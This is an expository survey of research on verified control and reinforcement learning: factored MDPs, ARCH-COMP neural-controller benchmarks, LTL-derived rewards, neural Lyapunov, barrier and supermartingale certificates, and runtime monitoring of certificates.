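The same three researchers study systems whose state consists of several variables in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025). A factored MDP has a separate transition rule for each variable, which can greatly reduce the number of transition probabilities to learn. With six variables that each take five values, there are 15,625 states, and a full transition table for one action has 244 million entries. If each variable's next value depends on only two variables, 750 entries are enough.

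### How large the systems are

A yearly event called ARCH-COMP provides a comparison for systems with neural controllers. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools and 12 benchmarks. The tools compute a region that contains every possible run, and most of them assume that the controller acts at fixed intervals. Three of the benchmarks are:

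| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Decisions per run | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 50 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car in front brakes |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers of 20 units | 10 | Reach a target region within 5 s |
| Steering a simple car model | 4 | 1 layer of 500 units | 50 | Reach a target region within 10 s |

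These networks and state spaces are about as small as Oxford's. The runs are longer than Bacci and Parker's, but the starting regions are tiny. In the simple car model, for example, each position coordinate may vary by only 0.05. Most importantly, the benchmarks contain no probabilities. Any disturbance is small and bounded, and the requirement must hold in every run, so the results can't be compared directly with a probability bound like 0.031.

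Even the ARCH-COMP tools' results are not always directly comparable. One tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at intervals, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this led to different results on two benchmarks.

As with the grids for images, the number of variables limits the Oxford methods to small systems. The drone's 25,515 regions amount to an average of only about five values per variable. The heating model uses 21 values for each room temperature, and at that resolution the drone would need 86 million regions. A more realistic drone model would also include the drone's orientation and how fast it is turning, which adds six variables and brings the total to about 650 million regions even at the coarse resolution. For Wicker and colleagues, halving the width of the cells in all four variables would multiply the 6 hours of certification by 16,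 to four days. They say that their method doesn't yet scale to the environments on which other researchers test reinforcement learning. One way around this growth is to prove the requirement with a function defined on the continuous states, without building a finite model.

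## Reinforcement learning from temporal logic

The control methods described so far start from a model of the system, written by an engineer or fitted to data. Reinforcement learning can work without one. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Designers usually write the reward by hand, and if they choose it badly, the agent can earn a lot of reward without doing what they wanted. Abate's group therefore derives the reward from a requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), so that maximising the reward should also maximise the probability of meeting the requirement.

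### Q-learning

Q-learning, the most widely used algorithm for finite problems, stores a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm multiplies a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. After a move from s to s′ that earns reward r, it updates

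Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the learning rate μ controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and μ follows a suitable schedule, the estimates converge to the true values. The best policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

### Turning a formula into a reward

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, call their method logically-constrained reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot on a 5-by-5 grid has to visit A, then B, and always avoid C. In LTL this is F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C. As in PRISM, a program translates the formula into an automaton, which here reads the label of each cell the robot enters:

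| Automaton state | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | A not yet visited | q₁ at A, q₃ at C |
| q₁ | A visited, B still to come | q₂ at B, q₃ at C |
| q₂ (accepting) | Both visited in order | q₃ at C |
| q₃ | C visited, requirement lost | None |

A run meets the requirement if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, which is the Büchi condition. Here that means reaching q₂ and never touching C.

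The agent learns on the product of the grid and the automaton, whose 25 × 4 = 100 states are pairs such as (cell 7, q₁). The program tracks the current automaton state and updates it from the label of each new cell, so it never has to build the product in advance.

A simple reward is 1 for every step that ends in q₂ and 0 otherwise, so going straight to B in q₀ gives no reward. Suppose μ is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. The first time the robot steps onto B in state q₁, the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The next time it makes the move just before that one, the estimate for the earlier move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The values spread backwards along the route from B to A and then, in state q₀, from A to the start.

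If the robot must visit both A and B repeatedly, rewarding every visit to A would encourage it to stay there. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore keep a list, called the accepting frontier, of the accepting sets the robot still has to visit. After visiting A, the robot gets a reward only for visiting B, and after visiting B, only for visiting A.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some formulas, such as "eventually stay at A forever", because no finite history shows whether the final stay has begun. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can express this formula by jumping from a part where it waits to a part where leaving A makes the run fail. The jump becomes an extra action, and the agent learns when to take it. All other transitions are deterministic.

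The traditional alternative, a deterministic Rabin automaton, can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In one comparison, a robot on a 5-by-5 grid had to keep visiting A and B while avoiding C. An earlier method used a Rabin automaton with 6 states, which gave a product of 150 states, and learning took 600 iterations. A limit-deterministic automaton with 3 states gave a product of 75 states, and learning took 50 iterations.

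### What converges, and when

For a finite MDP, Hasanbeig and colleagues state that Q-learning on the product converges to a policy that maximises the probability of meeting the formula. This rests on several assumptions:

- The agent tries every action in every product state infinitely often.
- The discount is "properly tuned".
- The agent can read the correct labels.

In this work, a policy "satisfies" a formula if it does so with any probability above zero, so a policy that succeeds once in a million runs counts. If no policy can succeed, the algorithm finds the one that reaches the most accepting sets. This doesn't help the robot above, because its automaton has only one accepting set, so all failing policies tie.

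The theorem does not cover continuous states. For these, Hasanbeig and colleagues approximate Q with a separate neural network for each automaton state and rely on experiments as evidence.

### Why a simple reward misleads

LTL is concerned with what happens in the long run, whereas a discounted reward also depends on how often and how soon. Compare two policies with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each accepting step:

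- The reliable policy is certain to reach an accepting state every 10 steps. It earns 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰ + …, or about 0.54.
- The risky policy reaches one at every step, but fails forever with probability 0.1. It earns 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 8.1.

The agent would learn the risky policy, which meets the requirement with probability 0.9, instead of the reliable one, which meets it with probability 1. A discount closer to 1 doesn't help. At 0.999 the discounted totals are about 899 for the risky policy and 99 for the reliable one, and their ratio approaches 9 as the discount approaches 1. Average reward per step also favours the risky policy, 0.9 to 0.1. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a four-state example in which maximising average reward leads to the wrong policy.

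So no constant discount is "properly tuned" for this example. Hasanbeig and colleagues also suggest a variable discount, which applies only when the agent collects a reward. If the discount at those steps is η, every run that accepts forever has a return of 1/(1−η), however long the gaps between rewards, and the reliable policy has the higher expected return. But a run that collects n rewards and then fails still gets 1−ηⁿ of that total. With η = 0.9 and 20 early rewards, that is 88%, so how close η must be to 1 depends on the environment.

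### Rewards that match the formula

Hahn and colleagues add an extra state t to the product. Every accepting transition leads to t with a small probability 1−ζ, and the agent maximises its chance of ever reaching t, with no discount for time. The reliable policy scores 1 and the risky one 0.9. The researchers prove that every ζ above some threshold gives the right policy. The condition (1−ζ)·f < δ is sufficient, where f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final behaviour, and δ is the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best.

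Even a ζ that is correct in theory can be too low in practice. One test used two chains with 41 states in total. The first was full of accepting transitions but led to a dead end, while the second had accepting transitions only at its end, where they repeated forever. In theory, the second chain scores higher for any ζ. But with 20 accepting transitions before the dead end and ζ = 0.5, the first chain would score 0.999999 against 1. At low values of ζ, Q-learning could not tell the chains apart and chose between them at random, so it met the requirement half the time. Its estimate for the first chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

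A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99 the agent needs 100 accepting transitions on average to reach t, which takes the reliable policy 1,000 steps. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) avoids this delay with an equivalent discounted reward.

In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) give the agent a reward r at each accepting state and multiply all later rewards by 1−r, so each reward is a fraction r of what remains of a total of 1. Other steps have a discount γ close to 1. The reward r grows with the number of accepting states visited so far, up to a limit U, so an agent that visits only a few accepting states before reaching a dead end receives little reward.

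They prove that suitable values of U and γ exist, and also give a formula for them:

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C·N + D)

Here C is the expected number of accepting states that a failing run visits before it gets stuck. D is the expected number of non-accepting states before a successful run settles, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting states after it settles. If these are unknown, one can use |S|/p_min for C and D, and |S| for N, where |S| is the number of states and p_min the smallest non-zero transition probability.

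The formula fails on the two policies above. They fit into an environment with 13 states and a p_min of 0.1, which gives U = 1/130 and γ = 1 − 1/1820. If every accepting state gives a reward of U, the reliable policy scores about 0.61 and the risky one 0.9. The formula leaves out the gap between competing policies, which Hahn and colleagues' condition includes. Increasing γ to 0.99999 raises the reliable policy's score to 0.99. The proof that suitable values exist is therefore unaffected, but an engineer can't rely on the formula to find them.

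Shao and Kwiatkowska also speed up learning by using each move several times. When the robot moves from one cell to the next in state q₀, the program works out what the same move would have led to in q₁ or q₂ and updates its estimates for those states too. They tested this on an 8-by-8 frozen lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. It had to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. With the extra updates, learning converged after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In an icy office environment, the time to reach the best policy fell from 97 to 28 seconds.

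Hasanbeig and colleagues' frontier reward, one of the three earlier methods, failed to converge on another task. Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute the failure to a lack of theoretical guarantees, so the two Oxford groups disagree about whether the 2019 theorem holds.

These repairs also leave the agent little incentive to finish quickly. LTL's "eventually" has no deadline, so reaching B after 10 steps is no better than after 10,000. Reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards as a task progresses, can't express everything that LTL can about infinite runs. Timed reward machines add clocks, so a reward can depend on reaching B within 20 steps of A.

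### The optimal policy and the trained policy

The theorems describe the policy that learning approaches in the limit, but training always stops after finitely many steps. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that such guarantees don't cover a trained policy that isn't optimal, except possibly when states and actions are finite. They propose turning the agent's learned values into a proof, an approach that belongs with the certificates in the next section.

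Requirements over infinite runs are hard to check from finite data. Suppose a robot patrols forever and has a 0.1% chance of hitting C on each lap. It is certain to hit C eventually, so it meets "always avoid C" with probability 0. Yet it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 laps without hitting C, and those laps would look the same as a perfect robot's. Data can settle the question only with outside knowledge, such as a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible outcome. If p_min is 1%, then 459 tries of an action without an accident show with 99% confidence that the action cannot cause one.

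Hasanbeig and colleagues estimate the success probability during training. The program counts how often each action led to each next state, then applies value iteration to the observed frequencies. Its estimates start at 1, except in states where the requirement can no longer be met. On a slippery 40-by-40 grid, the estimates agreed with PRISM's results.

However, the update as Hasanbeig and colleagues write it has the same weakness as the upper bounds in interval iteration, which get stuck at 1 wherever the agent can wait forever. It computes the highest probability of never making the requirement impossible to meet, rather than the highest probability of meeting it. On the slippery grid, even the "stay" action sometimes moves the robot, which may be why the problem did not appear there.

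The trained policies did well in experiments. In the arcade game Pacman, with more than 80,000 states and ghosts that chase the player 90% of the time, the agent learned a stable winning policy in about 80,000 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning never found one. In the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned in 10,000 episodes to fetch the key and open a door. DQN, a well-known general game-playing method, scored zero on average in this game. But DQN had only the screen and the score, while Hasanbeig and colleagues supplied a formula naming the key, the door and the skull, and reduced the screen to about 700,000 discrete states.

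The continuous test used a satellite image of a Martian canyon. A simulated rover had to visit one kind of target, then another, and avoid steep ground:

| Method | Samples | Training time | Success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network per automaton state | 7,168 | 96 s | 99% |
| Adaptive grid, 0.4 km cells | 27,886 | 1,732 s | 99% |
| Fitted value iteration | 40,000 | 4 s | 98% |

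Fitted value iteration is the fastest, but it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The one policy tested succeeded in 99 of 100 trials. By an exact binomial calculation, that policy's success rate is at least 93% with 99% confidence, assuming the trials were independent and had the same chance of success.

Shao and Kwiatkowska check trained policies more strictly, combining each one with the environment and using PRISM to compute its exact success probability. They can do this because they wrote the environment themselves, so the check tests the learning algorithm but cannot certify a robot in an unknown building. *LCRL* (2022) presents the Hasanbeig approach as a software tool.

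### Avoiding accidents during training

A standard agent has to visit a dangerous state to learn that it is dangerous. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, address this with a "safe padding", a set of states and actions that the agent currently expects to be safe. The agent starts with limited knowledge of its own dynamics and can perceive danger nearby. It blocks actions that it predicts to be unsafe, and the padding grows as its predictions improve. Hasanbeig et al. compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands, and stays up a little longer each time.

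On the slippery grid, 15% of the time a move goes to a random cell among the current one and its four neighbours, so a robot next to C has about a 3% chance of slipping into it while trying to stay put. A cautious agent would keep one cell away from C. If the only route to B runs past C, however, keeping that distance makes the task impossible, so the agent has to accept some risk. The protection also depends on the agent's initial knowledge, because an agent that underestimates how slippery the floor is can have an accident before its observations correct the estimate.

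SPoRt, which Abate's group presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, starts from a policy that is already safe and bounds how often an adapted version can violate the requirement. It does this by limiting how far the new policy departs from the old one. If no action becomes more than α times as likely in any state, no run of T steps becomes more than αᵀ times as likely, so the probability of a violation grows by at most the same factor.

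If the safe policy completes 4,603 independent test runs without a violation, its violation probability is at most 0.1% with 99% confidence. If α is 1.05 and a run has 50 steps, the adapted policy's violation probability is at most 1.15%. For 200 steps, α²⁰⁰ is about 17,000, so the bound is useless. The adapted policy also can't use any action that the safe policy never takes, because α would be infinite.

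### One policy for many formulas

The methods so far need a new automaton and new training for each new formula. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Abate presented at ICLR in 2025, trains a single policy for many formulas. The policy's input includes a sequence of labels that leads through the automaton to acceptance. For the robot, the sequence is "reach A without C, then reach B without C". A policy that has learned to follow such sequences can also try "B, then A", even if that formula never appeared in training.

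*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), which Abate and Jackermeier wrote with specialists in automata, uses automata whose states carry information about the task. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) studies how to represent the formula for the policy, and *Jaxolotl* (2026) is a benchmark suite for comparing agents that follow LTL instructions. The gap between optimal and trained policies is wider in this setting because the policy also has to generalise to formulas it has never seen.

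### Who writes the formula and labels the states

LTL formulas are easy to get subtly wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent loses a life when it falls too far, but Hasanbeig and colleagues' formula doesn't mention falling. The agent therefore learned only that falls don't help it reach the door.

A formula also treats all failures alike. Suppose one route takes the robot to B with probability 0.91 and otherwise into C, while another succeeds with probability 0.90 and otherwise leaves the robot stranded but unharmed. The agent will choose the first, although most owners would prefer the second. To avoid this, an engineer has to limit the probability of reaching C separately.

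Labels are the other weak point, because the theorem assumes that the agent reads them correctly. The Mars experiment used an elevation map to label high ground unsafe, so a proof would not have covered hazards missing from the map, such as loose sand on a gentle slope. Learning can also make labelling errors worse. If a camera mistakes a poster for B, the agent gets its reward in front of the poster and learns to go there.

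When nobody has written a formula for a task, DeepSynth, by Hasanbeig, Abate and others, infers an automaton from recorded runs while the agent is learning. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a similar method performed about as well as one with a hand-written automaton, but could learn an automaton that was too permissive when the data lacked important runs. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that the data can't identify the true reward machine if some label sequences never occur. If no recorded run ever enters C, for example, an automaton that forbids C and one that allows it fit the data equally well.

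## Neural networks as proof certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If it meets a few conditions on single steps, the requirement holds for whole runs. Abate's group trains neural networks to be certificates. These networks serve as proofs, unlike the networks in the earlier sections, which were being verified.

### Three classic certificates

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at an equilibrium. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. The usual intuition is stored energy, because a pendulum that keeps losing energy to friction must come to rest. However, energy does not quite meet the requirement of strict decrease, because the pendulum loses none at the instant it changes direction.

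A barrier function proves that a system is safe. It is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and it can never rise from 0 or below to above 0 as the system runs. The car from the section on controllers brakes at 1 m/s² behind a car with a constant speed. Let g be the gap, v the speed at which the gap closes, and B = v²/2 − g. While the car brakes, v²/2 and g fall at the same rate, so B stays constant. In a collision, g would reach 0 while v is positive, so B would be positive. With a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s, B is −2, so the cars never collide. With the 3-metre gap, B is 5, so B does not prove safety.

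A ranking function proves that a program terminates. It is never negative, and it falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the program stops. If a program removes one item from a list in each round, the length of the list is a ranking function. The fall must be at least a fixed amount because a positive number that halves at every step falls forever without reaching zero.

These conditions are usually sufficient but not necessary, so a failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the system is faulty. Giacobbe (2025) points out in *Neural certificates* that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. Engineers traditionally built these functions by hand from the physics of the system.

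### The loop between a learner and a solver

Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a way to automate the search. It combines training with an SMT solver, the kind of program that includes Z3. For a Lyapunov function V, the loop works like this:

1. Draw sample states and compute how the system moves from each of them.
2. Train a small network V on the samples. The training loss adds up the violations, such as negative values of V and positive rates of change.
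3. Ask the solver for any state, apart from the equilibrium, where V is not positive or does not fall.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, V is a certificate. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again.

The solver is needed because random samples can miss counterexamples. Suppose dx/dt = y − x³ and dy/dt = −x, and we want a Lyapunov function on the disc of radius 1. The learner might propose V = x² + y². Its rate of change is −2x⁴, which is negative at practically every random sample, because x is almost never exactly 0. The solver can still return the counterexample x = 0, y = 0.5, where the rate is 0.

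More training can't repair this candidate if the network can only represent quadratic functions. Near the equilibrium the system moves almost in circles, so a quadratic function that never rises along its trajectories has to be a multiple of x² + y². A more expressive network could learn V = x² + y² − ½xy³, which meets both conditions throughout the disc. The system is the introductory example in *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023). The paper's sample configuration specifies a quadratic network, so the run as printed can't meet the strict condition.

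Training can go wrong because the samples miss important regions, the optimiser gets stuck, or rounding distorts the weights. These errors affect only which candidate reaches the solver, and the solver checks that candidate for every state in the region. They can therefore prevent the loop from finding a certificate, but they can't make it accept a false one. The loop may also run forever, so in practice it stops after a set number of rounds.

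### Fossil 2.0

Fossil is the group's tool for this loop. Version 1.0 covered only Lyapunov and barrier functions, but version 2.0 proves seven properties:

- stability: runs that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it
- region of attraction: every run from a given set converges
- safety: no run from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set
- stable while avoid: runs converge and stay out of the unsafe set
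- reach while avoid: runs reach a goal set without first entering the unsafe set
- reach and stay while avoid: runs also remain in a final set forever
- reach, avoid and remain: the same, with a goal set that the user specifies

Reach while avoid permits a run to leave the goal afterwards and even to enter the unsafe set.

Fossil can also train a controller together with the certificate. The controller is a small network that outputs the action. Fossil inserts this network into the system's equations and proves the property for the resulting closed loop. A separate loss term rewards controllers that push the state towards the origin. An older approach, the control Lyapunov function, proves only that a suitable action exists in every state, so the system has to compute that action while it runs.

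Edwards and colleagues ran 17 benchmarks, each from ten random starting points. Seven of them are shown here, with times for successful runs only:

| Property | State variables | Trains a controller | Average time | Slowest run | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3 | No | 0.45 s | 1.2 s | 100% |
| Region of attraction | 3 | Yes | 42 s | 312 s | 100% |
| Safety | 8 | No | 124 s | 172 s | 70% |
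| Stable while avoid | 2 | Yes | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | 90% |
| Reach while avoid | 3 | No | 15 s | 79 s | 90% |
| Reach and stay while avoid | 3 | No | 29 s | 87 s | 100% |
| Reach, avoid and remain | 2 | Yes | 28 s | 106 s | 100% |

The benchmark with eight variables uses a network of ten linear units, so its certificate is a linear function. All the other benchmarks have two or three variables. The controllers are also small, with a single hidden layer of fewer than ten units.

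In a longer case study, Fossil took 50 seconds to find a controller and a certificate made of two networks for an inverted pendulum. Both state variables could start anywhere between −2 and 2 and had to reach the range ±0.1, then stay within ±0.2. The model is easier to control than a real pendulum because one of its two control inputs changes the angle directly, which a motor cannot do.

### Certificates for random systems

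When a system behaves randomly, its certificate may rise on some steps but must fall on average, so its value along a run is a supermartingale. For example, suppose a positive number x is multiplied at each step by 0.5 or 1.2 with equal chance. The expected factor is 0.85, so x is a supermartingale even though it rises on about half of the steps.

This is enough to bound the probability of rare events. Suppose x starts at 1 and the process stops as soon as x reaches 10. The expected value at the stop is at most 1, and x is never negative. If the chance of reaching 10 were more than 0.1, those runs alone would push the expected value above 1. So the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 0.1, even over an unlimited number of steps. This is an instance of Ville's inequality. Zikelic (2025) gives the corresponding rule for a barrier function, which must be at most 1 at the start and at least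 1/(1−p) in unsafe states to prove safety with probability p.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of function. For x³ the two factors are 0.125 and 1.728, which average 0.93, so x³ is also a supermartingale. For x to reach 10, x³ must rise from 1 to 1,000, so the chance of this is at most 0.1%. The true chance is at least 0.012%, the probability of thirteen increases in a row. Training a neural network is a way to search many such functions for one that gives a strong bound.

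The inequality requires a function that is never negative. A gambler who bets one dollar on each flip of a fair coin has an expected change of zero per flip, but with unlimited credit he is certain to be 10 dollars ahead at some point.

It also matters which process the bound covers. Suppose an operator resets x to 1 whenever it drops below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 10, x still falls on average, and the bound still limits the chance of reaching 10 before the first reset. But every reset brings another chance of reaching 10, so x is certain to reach it eventually. *The Treachery of Certificates* (Topos Institute, 2026), a talk abstract, warns that people often confuse the function with the random process it induces, and that soundness depends on the difference.

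### Requirements over infinite runs

Abate's group began with simple requirements. It published neural certificates for termination in 2021 and added bounds on the probability of reaching a target in 2023. It then moved on to all ω-regular requirements, a class that includes everything LTL can express.

An automaton turns any such requirement into a list of Streett pairs (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For "keep returning to the charger", A contains all states and B only the charger. For "eventually stay in the room forever", A contains everything outside the room and B is empty.

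A Streett supermartingale, which the group introduced at the CAV conference in 2024, proves that a run satisfies a pair with probability 1. Abate and colleagues define it as a function W ≥ 0 on a set I of states, together with a number ε > 0, such that:

- every run starts in I and never leaves it
- in states of A outside B, E[W(next state)] ≤ W(s) − ε
- in states outside both A and B, E[W(next state)] ≤ W(s)
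- in states of B, W may rise by any amount

W falls by at least ε on average at each step in A outside B, and it can rise on average only in B. Since W can't go below zero, a run can't keep visiting A without returning to B. If the robot from the first section moves one square towards its charger with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put, its distance from the charger is a certificate for "keep returning", with ε = 0.6.

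These certificates cover only requirements that hold with probability 1, while the group's 2025 certificates give lower bounds on the probability. But so far, neural networks have produced certificates only for simpler requirements such as termination, reachability, stability and reach-avoid. Abate and colleagues say that no data-driven method yet finds supermartingale certificates for ω-regular requirements in general.

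### When a true requirement has no certificate

A proof rule is complete if every system that meets the requirement has a certificate. The Streett rule is incomplete. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), writing with Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, give the example of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. If he falls into debt he can keep borrowing, but the coin is then biased against him. He is certain to end up in debt forever, but no certificate under the Streett rule proves it.

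The requirement is "be solvent only finitely often", so A contains the solvent states and B is empty. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall by ε on average at every solvent step, so the expected number of solvent steps could be at most W/ε, where W is its initial value. But a gambler with a fair coin and money in hand takes infinitely long on average to fall into debt, so no such function exists.

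Abate and Ichtchenko split the problem in two. For each Streett pair, they look for a region J from which the chance of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. They then prove that the run keeps reaching B or J. In the casino example, J is the set of states where the gambler is in debt. If he wins each bet with probability 0.45 while in debt, his chance of ever becoming solvent again is at most 0.82. Each spell of debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of being permanent, so the probability that he recovers infinitely often is 0. It remains to prove that he always falls into debt, and complete rules for this already exist.

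Suitable regions provably exist on any state space. When a requirement holds only with some probability, a further region I limits the proof to runs that stay inside it. The probability of staying in I is then a lower bound on the probability that the requirement holds, and choosing I suitably can bring this bound as close to the true probability as desired.

The resulting certificates build on termination rules that cover only countable state spaces, such as that of a program with integer variables, so they are complete only for those spaces. This excludes robots, whose positions and speeds are not countable. The theorem also guarantees only that a certificate exists, and the function may be too complicated for a network to represent or for a solver to check.

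### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already estimates a policy's value function V, the expected discounted reward from each state, with discount factor γ. Abate and colleagues (2026) prove that, with the right reward, W = 1/(1−γ) − V is a Streett supermartingale.

The reward is 1 in every state of B and in every state from which the run is certain never to visit A or B again. The theorem has three further hypotheses:

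- The run starts in a set I and never leaves it.
- From every state in I, the policy reaches a rewarded state with probability 1.
- The expected time to do so has a common upper bound for all states of A outside B.

Suppose a number starts at 100, halves at every step and picks up random noise of at most 0.1. It has to settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. It enters that range after exactly seven steps and earns a reward of 1 per step from then on. With γ = 0.99, the starting value V is 0.99⁷ × 100 = 93.2, so W is 6.8. After one step W is 5.9, and it reaches 0 when the number enters the range. W is in effect a discounted count of the steps left, and the third hypothesis, which the casino violates, guarantees that W never decreases too slowly.

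Finding the states from which a run never visits A or B again is unrealistic for most systems. A second theorem does not need them. It uses a reward in B and a penalty in A outside B, and discounts only in A and B. It requires an upper bound H on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. The reward must also be large enough relative to the penalty, at least 8.4 times as large for H = 7 and γ = 0.99.

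If W passes the supermartingale conditions, the certificate is valid wherever W came from, so an engineer doesn't have to verify these hypotheses. They only explain why the value function of a good policy is likely to pass. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time gets no certificate this way, because the theorems require success with probability 1.

The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid on which a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues tested one policy that always succeeds and one that doesn't. All eight successful policies received valid certificates and none of the others did, which matched PRISM's results. But PRISM can already check such small models without a certificate, and the value functions were computed exactly instead of learned. Errors in learned values could make W fail its check, and how to correct them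 is an open question.

### Solver cost, known dynamics and rounding

The solver takes most of the time. In Fossil's benchmark for the region of attraction, training took 0.03 of the 42 seconds on average. Researchers elsewhere try to call the exact verifier less often. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural safety certificate similar to a barrier function. An ordinary attack looks for violations only near its current point and often misses some, so the verifier starts too early and has to find them itself. The paper's method first uses decision trees to map whole regions of violations, as RF-ProVe does for preimages. With this method, the verifier finished sooner on all the paper's benchmarks.

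The solver also needs the equations of the system. Clement and colleagues learn them from data as a ReLU network, and their safety theorem assumes that this network matches the real dynamics exactly throughout the certified region, which a trained network will hardly ever do. Abate describes a method he developed with Luke Rickard and Kostas Margellos that drops the solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples. It doesn't need the equations, but its guarantee lacks the certainty of the solver's check.

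Numerical precision is a problem near an equilibrium. The solver dReal accepts answers within a small tolerance, so it can't distinguish a very slow fall from none. In the example above, x² + y² falls at a rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ at a distance of 0.01 from the equilibrium. So when Fossil uses dReal for a Lyapunov function, it leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, and the proof covers convergence to the ball instead of the point. A controller also runs in floating-point arithmetic, while the solver works with real numbers, so the proof needs enough margin to cover rounding errors.

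Most of the methods for random systems assume that time passes in steps. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends neural certificates to random systems in continuous time and bounds the probability of reaching, avoiding and staying in given sets.

### Monitoring a certificate in use

If a system may behave differently from its model, one can test the certificate while the system runs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) propose a program that monitors a single run and raises an alarm when the certificate's value no longer falls as it should. One member of the team is at Oxford.

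Their example is a robot that moves 1 cm towards its target at each step but slips back 1 cm with probability 0.25. Its distance from the target falls by 0.5 cm per step on average, which proves that it will arrive. On a slope it slips more often, so the proof may fail. A single slip is weak evidence of a slope, since slips also happen on flat ground.

The monitor therefore keeps a running score, like a gambler's wealth, that starts at 1. Suppose it multiplies the score by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. If the slip probability is 0.25, the expected factor is exactly 1, so the score is a supermartingale and, by Ville's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the robot slips half the time, this typically happens after about 32 steps. The real monitor adjusts its bets based on past observations,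 and one version gives more weight to observations from nearby states.

The 5% limit applies to false alarms, and there is no similar general limit on missed violations. The version that uses nearby states did best in most tests:

| Change to the real system | Runs with an alarm, out of 50 | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 50 | 3,043 observations |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 50 | 732 observations |
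| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | – |
| Controller 5% weaker | 16 | – |
| Controller 20% weaker | 50 | 2,264 observations |

When the controller was 5% weaker, the certificate was wrong at every step, but the effect was too small to distinguish from noise. When the controller and certificate were both neural networks, the monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs under changed conditions. Giacobbe and colleagues don't count how many of those runs actually broke the certificate, so it may have held in some of the runs without an alarm.

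An alarm also doesn't prevent an accident, and it may come thousands of steps after the change. Clement and colleagues instead use their certificate to filter each action. The program predicts the next state, and if that state is outside the certified region, the program replaces the action with one from a backup controller. They report no violations in simulation or on a small physical race car. The filter can act before anything goes wrong, but unlike the monitor, it needs a correct model of the next step.

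## Neural perception and autonomous vehicles

The controllers and certificates described so far assume that the system's state is known. A car has to estimate its state from cameras and other sensors, often partly with a neural network. Kwiatkowska and Parker's groups have tested such networks in isolation, and have also built models in which a planner gets information about its environment only through a network.

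### Tests on driving components

Laser scanners on vehicles produce three-dimensional point clouds, unlike the images used by the traffic-light and traffic-sign classifiers in earlier sections. In 2019, Wicker and Kwiatkowska attacked networks for point-cloud data by hiding points, much as an obstruction would. In the worst case, hiding at most 6.5% of the occupied space reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%.

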